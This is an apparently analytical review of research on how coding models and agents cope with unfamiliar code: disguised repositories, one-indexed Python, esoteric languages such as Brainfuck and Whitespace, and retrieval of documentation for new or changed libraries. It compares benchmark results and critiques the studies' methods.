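In one Django problem, a programmer had written a custom `get_FOO_display` method, where `FOO` is a field's name, and Django overwrote it with an automatic version. With the original names, the agent searched for the method in the folder `django/db/models`. It found two files and saw that Django installs its own method without checking whether one already exists. It submitted a fix after 37 actions.

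In the disguised project, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models`. The agent listed all the Python files, searched the source code and the tests, and read configuration files. Even after finding the right code, it wrote a small program to reproduce the bug. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

The translator also changes names in the problem description, so searching for the method's new name should still have worked. The agent could repair the bug with or without the disguise, but in the disguised repository it seems to have lost a good idea of where to look and the confidence to stop looking.

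Longer searches could also explain some of the failures. Chen and colleagues stopped each attempt after 250 actions, and the disguised Django problem took nearly that many. If other attempts ran out of actions, part of the drop in pass@1 reflects slower work and would shrink with a higher limit.

### The control on newer problems

Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes problems harder, using 110 problems that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The problems came from the March 2026 edition of *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps collecting new problems from GitHub. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of them both with the original projects and with the full disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the problems harder.

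The unchanged score is weak support for that conclusion because it represents only 19 problems solved by one model. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer problems after the disguise, and 24% of 19 is only four or five problems. Ordinary variation between runs could hide a drop of that size, and *SWE-rebench* warns that an agent's result can vary significantly from one run to the next. The control does make a drop of 11.2 percentage points, as on SWE-bench Verified, unlikely, since that would have left only about seven solved problems. But a model that solves so few problems would probably lose fewer points anyway.

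The number of actions is better evidence, because it uses all 110 problems and not just the 19 that the model solved.

| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Pass@1, disguised | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Actions, original | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| Actions, disguised | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Increase in actions | 76% | 8% |
| Increase in text read by the model | 255% | 22% |

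On the newer problems, the agent needed only 8% more actions when the project was disguised, which suggests that the new names alone don't make a project much harder to search. With the original names, it took fewer actions on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer problems, and the disguise removed that advantage. This fits well with the idea that familiarity had been saving it work. Some of the difference could also arise because the agent failed on most of the newer problems and may have given up on them early whether or not the project was disguised.

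Even if lost familiarity explains most of the drop, the agent may have been familiar with either the problem or the project, and only knowledge of the project would help it fix future Django bugs. The disguise removes both kinds of familiarity, and the control can't separate them because the model can't have trained on the newer problems' fixes and may also know their projects less well. Chen and colleagues report that, among the newer problems, the extra work was greater in older and more widely used projects, which suggests that knowledge of the project matters.

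The figures from Liang and colleagues suggest that memory of particular problems matters as well. o3 named the right file 20 percentage points more often for SWE-bench Verified than for recent problems in the same projects. Knowing the projects can't easily explain that gap, unless the recent problems were harder or involved newer files. The cleanest test would be to disguise Django and use only bugs reported after the model's release. The model would know the project but not the fixes, so if the disguise lowered its score more on older bugs, the extra drop would be a better measure of recall.

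A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues used 144 questions about how three projects, Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, work. The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7, mostly because of the new names. DeepSeek's score hardly changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but it took 43% more actions. DeepSeek also lost less than GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, where it explored far more. An agent can apparently make up for much of what it no longer recognises by searching longer.

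### Other altered repositories

Two other studies altered real projects and also found lower scores, but they provide less evidence about the cause. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models predict the value that a test expects, which often required following code through several files. It then rewrote the tests with new inputs and outputs while keeping the logic the same. All seven models did worse on the rewritten tests, which the paper attributes partly to memorisation. This is plausible because the original values are public, but the new inputs also require new calculations, which may be harder. The task was difficult in any case, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 69.1% even when it received exactly the files it needed.

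*RepoMirage* tested larger models on SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues routed imports through chains of four extra files and moved constants into separate data files. They also renamed the file that needed fixing and placed slightly altered copies of it nearby. The programs behaved as before, but the average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 70.6% to 54.4%, and GPT-4.1 from 38.4% to 18.2%. The agents opened an average of 13 files per problem instead of 5.

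So larger models also do worse in an altered project. But Li and colleagues added decoy files and long import chains to test whether agents can piece together information from many files. These changes would slow down a human newcomer too, so the drop doesn't measure familiarity.

Their results on the unaltered projects may be more relevant here. GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the problems it solved. One would expect this of a model that already knows the project, but the problem description sometimes reveals where to look. Liang and colleagues found that 27% of SWE-bench Verified descriptions do.

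Li and colleagues also gave agents a short description of how they had rearranged each project. With it, GPT-5's success rate at restoring a missing link in a chain of imports rose from 11% to 82%. The description nearly gave the answer, but the result shows that GPT-5 could make the repair once it knew how the project was organized.

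## Programming languages that are rare in the training data

A disguised Django project is still written in Python, which probably makes up a large part of every code model's training data. A model can use much less of what it knows when it writes in a rare language. The task is usually harder too, because many rare languages are awkward to use or work unlike any common one. The fairest test therefore changes the language as little as possible.

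### Python that counts from one

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. If `xs` is the list `[3, 8, 5]`, then `xs[1]` is 8 in Python and 3 in ThonPy. MATLAB and R also count from one, so anyone who moves between R and Python routinely makes the same adjustment.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on HumanEval problems. The models predicted a program's output in one task and wrote the program in the other. The researchers also checked whether the models had understood the new rule by giving them very simple programs, such as one that picks a single item from a list. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it still did worse in ThonPy than in Python, as did the other models.

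McCoy and colleagues' account of improbable outputs would predict this, because correct ThonPy often looks like a Python bug. For example, in ThonPy `xs[len(xs)]` gives the last item of a list, but in Python it raises an error.

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the unfamiliar rule. The HumanEval solutions were already public in 2023, and a memorised Python solution is wrong in ThonPy wherever it uses a list position, so some of the gap may arise because models can no longer rely on memorised solutions. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

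Their arithmetic test separates familiarity from difficulty better. The models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Every model did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the results. How common a base was in the training data seems to have mattered more than how closely it resembled base 10.

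An unusual request can also cause errors in parts of a program unrelated to what makes the request unusual. GPT-3.5 wrote syntactically valid code 99% of the time when asked to draw an object, but only 62–75% of the time when the drawing had to be upside down or rotated, even though the rules of syntax were the same.

But the models that did best under the usual rules mostly did best under the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the skill carries over, and they describe reasoning and reciting as lying on a continuum.

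The closest thing to a repeat on recent models is weak evidence. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on tasks that included programs that count from one. It scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and wrong items. GPT-5 scored 71.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 at predicting the outcome of the altered programs. The paper gives no matching score for predicting the outcome under normal counting. GPT-5 scored only 67.4 when it had to identify the outcome in the ordinary version, without predicting it, so much of the shortfall from 100 may come from the format of the test.

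### EsoLang-Bench

Sharma and Chopra, by contrast, tested five languages that almost nobody uses for practical work. The table shows the best score across their five models and five prompting methods.

| Language | What a program consists of | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | Ordinary code | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 6.2% |
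| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of commands that can run in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty, range from printing "Hello World" to the Josephus problem. A program must pass six tests to count as a solution. In Python, the weakest models in the published results solved 79 of the 80. In the five rare languages, no model solved anything above the easiest level. GPT-5.4 scored 11.2% in Befunge-98 by solving nine easy problems with feedback from the interpreter, the software that runs the programs. Without feedback, giving GPT-5.4 eight tries per problem raised its Befunge-98 score only from 5.0% to 8.8%.

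The type of failure also differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to rarity. They argue that a model can learn a language's syntax from a little training text, but not from almost none. Their own counts don't fit this explanation, because they group Befunge-98 with the better-represented languages although it has fewer repositories than Whitespace.

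The zero for Whitespace is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Sharma and Chopra describe the language as ignoring visible characters, yet they report that the interpreter rejected programs at the first visible character. Even if it had ignored them, the spaces in any English text would probably have broken those programs. According to the paper's list, the solved examples in some prompts were three of the benchmark's own problems. A model could have scored 3.8% by copying them, but every model scored zero. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenizers can reproduce a working Whitespace program, but something else in the setup may have gone wrong.

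### Rare languages or hard ones

Like Brainfuck, the other four languages are awkward by design. jaseg (2026), a social media user, objected that people would also do worse in them. Sharma and Chopra partly agree, saying that the exotic syntax contributes more to the benchmark's difficulty than the lack of training data. One of them wrote working solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation the models received and an interpreter to check the results. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how well an ordinary programmer would do.

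In an appendix, they reply that difficulty alone doesn't push scores this low. They point out that AI systems have reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on a 56-year-old method for multiplying matrices. They also say that models stay accurate in Rust, which is less common than Python. Their last example is a task that involves recognising a certain kind of mathematical function. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell gradually from about 1.0 to about 0.2 as the functions went from 2 to 100 layers of nesting, whereas scores on their own benchmark drop straight to zero after the easiest level.

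The reply isn't convincing, because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. Solving an Olympiad problem requires a good idea, while adding two numbers in Brainfuck requires hardly any ideas but many symbols in exactly the right order. Someone could excel at Olympiad problems and still be unable to write Brainfuck. Some of the mathematical results also came from specialised systems such as AlphaProof, not from the models in the benchmark.

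Brainfuck may not be especially rare. If tags miss the same share of Brainfuck repositories as Python repositories, there are about 64,000 Brainfuck repositories, compared with 2,900 for Gleam, a practical language. The true number is probably lower, but Brainfuck could easily be more common in training data than Gleam.

Sharma and Chopra concede that they haven't proved the cause. They say proof would require inventing a mini-language of fixed complexity and training some models on more of it than others. That experiment would settle the matter for small models at least, and it seems quite feasible.

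### The limit on response length

Sharma and Chopra limited each response to 32,000 tokens, which may also have contributed to the low scores. They report no runs with a different limit. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 reason at length before they answer, and services usually count that reasoning towards the limit. The programs can also be long. In a later study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters to add two whole numbers, and one of 32,522 characters for another easy problem. A single token often covers several repeated symbols, so these programs might fit into one response, but they would leave less room for reasoning.

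Truncated programs can't explain most of the failures. A Brainfuck program that stops partway will often have an unclosed bracket, which the interpreter rejects, and rejections made up only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's failures in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. But if a model used up its tokens before it began to answer, the response would be empty. An empty file is a valid Brainfuck program that prints nothing, so the researchers' software might have recorded it as an ordinary wrong answer. The published figures don't rule this out. A few runs with a higher token limit would have shown whether it happened.

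### Coding agents in the same languages

The later study suggests that allowing only one response hurt results more than limiting the response's length. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It had a short reference card for the language and could run programs without limit. It had up to three attempts at each problem to pass six hidden tests. The limit of 32,000 tokens now applied to each turn, and an agent could take many turns.

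The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved, next to its score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
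| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 failed one problem out of 320. In the earlier test, it had solved no more than nine in any of these languages. Results from three separate sessions never differed by more than two problems.

The six models score within seven percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores in Brainfuck range over more than 90 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that familiar benchmarks don't show large differences in ability. That is plausible, but SWE-bench Verified also has flawed tests and public solutions, which could narrow the gaps between scores. The results in Kimi's row are also uncertain, because the study's list of settings identifies the model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier Kimi model.

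The six agents scored lowest in Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages. Their average scores were 84% in Whitespace, 48% in Shakespeare, 48% in Befunge-98 and 35% in Brainfuck. In a public collection of code, the researchers counted about ten times as many files in Brainfuck as in Whitespace or Befunge-98, and a hundred times as many as in Shakespeare. Among these languages, how awkward a language is to use matters more than the amount of training data.

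Being able to run programs didn't help every agent. When the researchers capped the number of test runs per problem, Opus did better with each increase in the cap, while Haiku solved almost nothing at any cap. Writing more didn't explain the differences between agents. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much output as Sonnet.

### Writing Brainfuck by way of Python

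The two strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, a technique the researchers call metaprogramming. Nobody had told them to do this. Opus wrote its first three programs by hand, and the longest was 115 characters. Its first attempt to add two whole numbers was a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library for generating Brainfuck, and its second attempt, the program of 24,500 characters, passed. It kept using the library on later problems.

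A simplified function of the kind such a library contains might look like this:

```python
def add(source, target):
    go_to(source)
    emit("[-")
    go_to(target)
    emit("+")
    go_to(source)
    emit("]")
```

The function writes code that adds the number in a source cell to a target cell by repeatedly lowering the source by one and raising the target by one. The helper `go_to` tracks the current position and writes the arrows needed for each move. If the program starts at the target, the function writes `>[-<+>]` when the source is one cell to the right and `>>>>>>[-<<<<<<+>>>>>>]` when it is six cells to the right. The model only has to specify the cells, and Python counts the arrows. Webb and colleagues' version of GPT-4 did much the same when it used code to look up positions in a shuffled alphabet.

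Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by making the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. The table combines GPT-5.4's results from both studies.

| GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with a manual | 2 (2.5%) |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 5 (6.2%) |
| Agent writing Brainfuck directly | 29 (36%) |
| Agent free to write a generator | 79 (98.8%) |

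Opus solved 27 problems directly and 64 with a generator. Both agents also did much worse when they had to write Befunge-98 directly.

The comparison probably overstates the value of generators. To stop the agents from using them, the researchers removed access to the command line, which an agent could also have used to run a batch of tests or count the symbols in a program it had written itself. Even without a generator, a model that solved five problems with limited feedback solved 29 as an agent, so persistence and testing account for a good part of the improvement.

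In another variation, the researchers told the agents which language to write their generators in.

| Language of the generator | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Rust | 55 | 79 |
| None (direct Brainfuck) | 27 | 29 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agents need a familiar general-purpose language, but not Python in particular. The results are better evidence that Python is unnecessary than that familiarity is necessary. Python, JavaScript and Rust are all familiar, but they also all have named variables and functions, which would help anyone produce thousands of Brainfuck symbols. To show that familiarity matters, the researchers would need to test an unfamiliar language with the same features, such as Gleam. If GPT-5.4 could write its generators in Gleam and still solve nearly 80 problems, its success would depend on those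 features rather than on familiarity.

### Advice and helper code

A description of this method is not enough for an agent to use it. The researchers gave three weaker agents a written summary of how Opus had worked, with instructions to treat Python as a compiler, build reusable parts and test everything. In a further condition, the researchers also gave them some of the stronger agents' general-purpose Python code, which contained no solved problems.

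| Problems solved, out of 80 | Unaided | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice had almost no effect, but the code brought Sonnet up to Opus's level in Brainfuck and past it in Befunge-98. The large gain in Brainfuck is unsurprising because the files contained ready-made code for the hard parts, including multi-digit arithmetic, though Haiku couldn't put even these parts together.

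The gain in Befunge-98 is odder. The researchers describe the helper code as tools for building generators, but the only program they list for Befunge-98 is a simulator that runs Befunge-98 code, which the agents could already do with the test software. Perhaps the simulator helped because it also describes the language exactly, in Python, which a model can read more easily than a reference card. If so, translation into a familiar language helped GPT-5.4 mini understand Befunge-98 as well as write it.

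### Why both sides can claim the result

The agents' success supports the view that models are more accurate when the input is closer to their training data. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems when it could make the task familiar by working in Python, but barely a third when it had to write the unfamiliar code itself.

People who think models learn general procedures can reply that this is what a competent programmer would do. Hardly anyone would choose to write 24,500 symbols of Brainfuck by hand, and compilers exist so that people don't have to write machine code. The agent also needed to understand Brainfuck, which knowing Python didn't teach it. It had to work out how to represent negative numbers, carry digits and make decisions using eight commands, then build that into a generator and find its own mistakes. Very little of this can have been in the training data in a form it could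 copy.

The reply is the stronger of the two, mainly because of its results on Shakespeare, the rarest of the four languages. GPT-5.4 solved at most two Shakespeare problems in the first study, but all 80 as an agent. According to Sharma and colleagues, the strong agents could write Shakespeare directly, so generators were not their main strategy. Shakespeare programs look like English, which may have made them easier to write. But if rarity set a firm limit on what a model can do, running programs and reading the results shouldn't have overcome it.

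Rare languages are still harder for models. The first attempt is often wrong, and the agent must then do more work to correct it. Weaker agents can't do that work, so they fail. The effect of the helper code also gives some support to people who emphasise context, since adding a few files to the workspace raised the number of problems GPT-5.4 mini solved from 5 to 53.

### Less common languages in practical use

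Results in Brainfuck don't carry over directly to practical languages such as OCaml, Racket or Ada. Nobody has to maintain a Brainfuck program, so it doesn't matter that the generated code is enormous and unreadable. A team that uses Gleam wants Gleam code it can read and change. An agent could write the program in Python and translate it, but the translation would have to follow Gleam's conventions, and hidden tests of the program's output wouldn't show whether it did.

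Older models given a single attempt tend to score low in practical languages that are rare in their training data, as GPT-4o did in Gleam, OCaml and Haskell. Similarity to a common language also matters, which may be why the models in Giagnorio and colleagues' study did better in Lua than in R. Training on Python helps less with Gleam and OCaml because those languages work quite differently.

Sharma and Chopra cite MultiPL-E, a benchmark that covers 18 languages, as evidence that leading models remain accurate in less common mainstream languages. Their example, Rust, is widely used, so it is weak evidence about Ada or Racket. The Gleam result is weak evidence about current agents because it comes from single attempts by an old model. The agents' results suggest that a strong model with a compiler and time to test would do far better. The obvious next experiment is to give agents the same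 exercises in Python, OCaml, Ada and Gleam, test the code, and have experienced users of each language review it.

Code in a familiar language can still depend on unfamiliar rules. Companies often have their own configuration formats and internal tools, which don't appear in public code. Sharma and colleagues give this as a reason to study obscure languages, and they cite evaluations by the software company Convex in which AI coding tools broke rules specific to its platform. These cases may resemble ThonPy more than Brainfuck, because most of the code looks ordinary and the model may follow the usual rule where the local one differs.

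### The preference for Python

A model's familiarity with Python can also affect which language it picks when the user doesn't specify one. Lukas Twist and others (2025), whom Sharma and colleagues cite, documented a bias towards Python in models' choices of languages and libraries. The agents in the Brainfuck study also chose Python for their generators without being told to. This is only weak evidence of a bias, because the test software ran on Python and its commands appeared in the instructions, so an agent could be sure that Python was installed.

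Python was also a good choice for that job. A generator runs once and doesn't have to be fast, and Opus solved nine more problems with Python than with Rust. GPT-5.4 did equally well with either.

Python is a worse default for a program that must respond within microseconds or fit on a small device, where Rust or Ada may suit the job much better. Python can still be reasonable there if a model writes it much more reliably, since a correct program that runs slowly may be more useful than a fast one with bugs. The developers of Claude Code chose TypeScript partly for this kind of reason. The argument gets weaker as models improve in other languages. GPT-5.4 could evidently write good Rust, so if such a model still chooses Python for a program that has to be fast, the cause is more likely habit than lack of skill.

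## Whether retrieved examples and documentation help with unfamiliar code

Helper code made some of the weaker agents much better at Brainfuck, and many programming tools look for such material automatically. They search a store of code or documentation and add what they find to the model's context, which engineers call retrieval augmentation. Suppose a developer asks for a function that emails a receipt, in a project that has its own email code. A typical system then works like this:

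1. Index: before any request arrives, the software splits the project's code and documentation into chunks, such as single functions, and computes an embedding for each one.
2. Query: it computes an embedding for the developer's request in the same way.
3. Rank: it sorts the chunks by how similar their embeddings are to the request's, so a function called `send_template_mail` should come near the top.
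4. Insert: it copies the best few chunks into the prompt.
5. Generate: the model writes the new function with those chunks in its context.

Retrieval can draw on the project's entire codebase, as in the definition in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026), or on the web. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) works out which libraries a task needs and searches for their official documentation. It extracts import statements and short usage examples from it, and drops any that are outdated or don't fit the task. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), whether retrieval helps or harms depends on three choices: what to fetch, when to fetch it and how much of it to use.

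### How much weight to give retrieved text

In Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, the influence of retrieved text is a single number that one can look up. The researchers ran a trained language model over a collection of text. For every position, they stored the model's internal representation of the context together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system finds the stored contexts closest to the current one, and each of them votes for the token that followed it. A neighbour at distance $d$ has a vote proportional to $e^{-d}$, so closer ones count for more. The system then mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

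$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. In an example with invented probabilities, the code so far ends in `torch.`, and a model trained mostly on older code gives `lstsq` a probability of 80% and `linalg` 15%. The search returns three stored lines. Two, at distance 1, continue with `linalg`, and one, at distance 2, continues with `lstsq`. Their weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, so together they give `linalg` a probability of 84%.

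| | `lstsq` (old) | `linalg` (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone ($\lambda = 0$) | 80% | 15% |
| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 64% | 32% |
| $\lambda = 0.65$ | 38% | 60% |
| Neighbours alone ($\lambda = 1$) | 16% | 84% |

The new name becomes the more probable one once $\lambda$ passes about 0.49. The two middle values in the table worked best for Khandelwal and colleagues. A weight of 0.25 was best when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted more Wikipedia text, and 0.65 was best when it predicted books and could search other books. The best weight for retrieved text was higher when the input was further from the training data.

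When the Wikipedia model could search books, its perplexity on books fell from 34.84 to 20.47. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so retrieval closed about half the gap in loss without any further training. These experiments used prose and a small model, so they show that retrieval can help with unfamiliar text but give little evidence of how much it would help with code.

Current code models have no $\lambda$ for adjusting the influence of retrieved text. The text goes into the context, and the network's weights determine how strongly it affects each token. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) comes closest to restoring this control by altering a model's internal activations to push the model towards either the information in the prompt or what it learned in training.

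### Missing facts

Retrieved text may supply facts the model lacks, such as a function's new name. It may also contain a pattern that leads the model to use something it learned in training. On the simplest Bayesian account, context can have only this second effect.

In a test by Google, the model fairly clearly lacked facts it needed. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) explains that a Gemini model's training data can't describe the model itself and may lack recent changes to the library that programmers use to call it. Google therefore wrote an agent skill, a package of instructions and current documentation that a coding agent can consult. The skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2% to 96.6%. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the test had 117 tasks and that newer Gemini models gained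 far more from the skill than older ones.

Google tested its own documentation on its own library, so the tasks probably depended on facts in the documentation. Even so, a model that gets almost everything right after reading it has no serious difficulty with the unfamiliar library other than not knowing those facts. The difference between older and newer models also suggests that models have become better at using documentation, so results from older models may understate what retrieval can do now.

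### Examples for unfamiliar languages

Documentation helped much less in EsoLang-Bench. Every prompt included the language's full documentation, but with that alone, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the five rare languages. Sharma and Chopra then added three solved problems to each prompt and report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which matches the average change in the best score for each language. Across all five models, the published scores work out to only five more solutions in 2,000 attempts, a gain of 0.25 points.

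Examples helped much more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*. They raised accuracy from 16.67% to 30.82% in a language called Pyth, and from 51% to 65% on HumanEval problems in another language, Minipy. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's syntax, which they say is so close to Python's that examples let a model reuse its knowledge of Python.

Pyth looks nothing like Python, so that explanation can't be right as it stands. Every function, variable and statement is a single character, according to Esolang's *Pyth*, and operators come before the numbers they apply to. To add two and two, a programmer writes `+2 2`, as Pyth's documentation shows. But Pyth programs compile into Python, so the underlying operations are familiar even though the text isn't. If that is why the examples worked, similarity of ideas mattered much more than similarity of appearance.

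The two experiments also used different kinds of examples. Sharma and Chopra chose three easy problems that showed basic loops, arithmetic and input. In the Pyth experiment, the researchers had DeepSeek write solutions, checked them by hand, and inserted the correct ones into later prompts. A model could already write everything in those examples, although the checking added information about which attempts were right. The gain therefore seems to come more from activating partial knowledge than from learning a language from nothing. Some of the gain may also come from using examples and test problems from the same benchmark, since they could be quite similar.

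Sharma and Chopra conclude that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. Their result is weak evidence for this, because a model can learn something from three examples and still be unable to write a whole working program. The later study of coding agents by Sharma and colleagues also counts against the conclusion, because GPT-5.4 evidently learned the Shakespeare language from its context once it could test its programs.

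### New projects and private libraries

An unfamiliar project in a popular language is a more common problem than an unfamiliar language. *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Arakelyan, Das and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earlier studies of this problem and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers grouped JavaScript functions by organisation, project and folder, then had Codex write functions from their descriptions, with up to eight examples in the prompt. The scores below measure how closely the code resembled the human version, from 0 to 100.

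| Examples in the prompt | New folder | New project | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Random functions from elsewhere | 16.8 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| Functions from the same place | 25.7 | 24.6 | 23.9 |

Random functions from unrelated projects roughly tripled Codex's score. They can't have contained facts about the new project, so they must have helped by showing Codex what kind of output to produce. Functions from the same place added another 7 to 9 points, but Codex did about as well when Arakelyan and colleagues retrieved similar functions from other organisations' code. Most of the benefit apparently came from the code's similarity rather than from project-specific facts.

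The scoring method makes that conclusion less secure, because a model can score well on resemblance by copying a project's style even if the function doesn't work. OpenAI also didn't disclose Codex's training data, so it may have included some of these functions.

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) studied four less common Python libraries, which together contain 1,017 functions and similar components. Retrieved documentation improved the models' results by 83% to 220%, and its code examples were especially useful. These are relative gains, so the absolute improvements may be smaller than they sound. For example, a rise from 10% to 25% is a relative gain of 150%.

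Retrieval can fail because the search returns the wrong pages or because the model misuses the right ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, ruled out the first cause by giving models an exact description of every library function a task needed. They used two recent libraries, numba-cuda and ndonnx, that the models had probably not trained on. The table shows pass@1 without and with the descriptions.

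| Model | numba-cuda, without | numba-cuda, with | ndonnx, without | ndonnx, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 20.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.9% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.0% | 39.0% | 27.2% | 37.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the gains for numba-cuda were small, at 5 to 9 points. The gains for ndonnx were larger, at 11 to 21 points, but every model still failed more than half the ndonnx tasks, even with perfect information. The scores without descriptions are above zero partly because a model can solve some tasks in ordinary Python without using the library.

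Two published failures suggest that the models may have learned NumPy, the popular numerical library that ndonnx resembles, so well that they followed its rules despite the description they were given. The description of `ndonnx.multiply` stated that at least one input had to be an ndonnx array, but the model passed in the raw data. `ndonnx.where` needed a condition and two values, but the model gave it only the condition. Both calls would be valid in NumPy. This is the same kind of mistake as writing ordinary Python when the task calls for ThonPy.

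Zhang and colleagues found that training models on the library helped more than giving them its documentation, at least for the models they tested. Their system had a model write exercises from the documentation, discarded those whose solutions failed to run or didn't do what was asked, and trained the model on the rest. This raised pass rates by 14 to 32 points compared with no documentation. The filtering was needed because 46% of the solutions DeepSeek-V3 wrote for ndonnx in an earlier trial had obvious errors when run. A company would have to repeat the training for each model it used.

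### Libraries that change

Popular libraries can be harder in one respect, because a model may have learned an older version thoroughly. *GitChameleon* (2024) tested this with 116 Python problems, each tied to a particular version of a library. Its successor, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), has 328 problems from 26 libraries. In one, the model must draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn charting library and adjust its smoothing. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw`, the option's old name, instead of the `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` options used in that version.

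Misra and colleagues chose software versions from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably trained on both the old and new ways of writing the code. The hard part was producing the right one on request. Retrieved documentation helped moderately.

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% |
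| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with documentation, 59.4%. Part of the remaining gap arose because the search found, on average, only about half of the relevant documents. Showing GPT-4.1 the error from a sample test and letting it try again helped more than documentation did, raising its score to 63.4%. That comparison favours the error messages, since they could reveal exactly which rule the program had broken.

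In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. They had 11 models write a short program using each change. The models' training had ended before these releases, so they were unlikely to have seen the changes. Some prompts contained only a note describing the change, and others also included the full documentation.

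| Average across models | Note only | Note and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that used the change at all | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Of those, programs that ran without an error | 42.6% | 66.4% |

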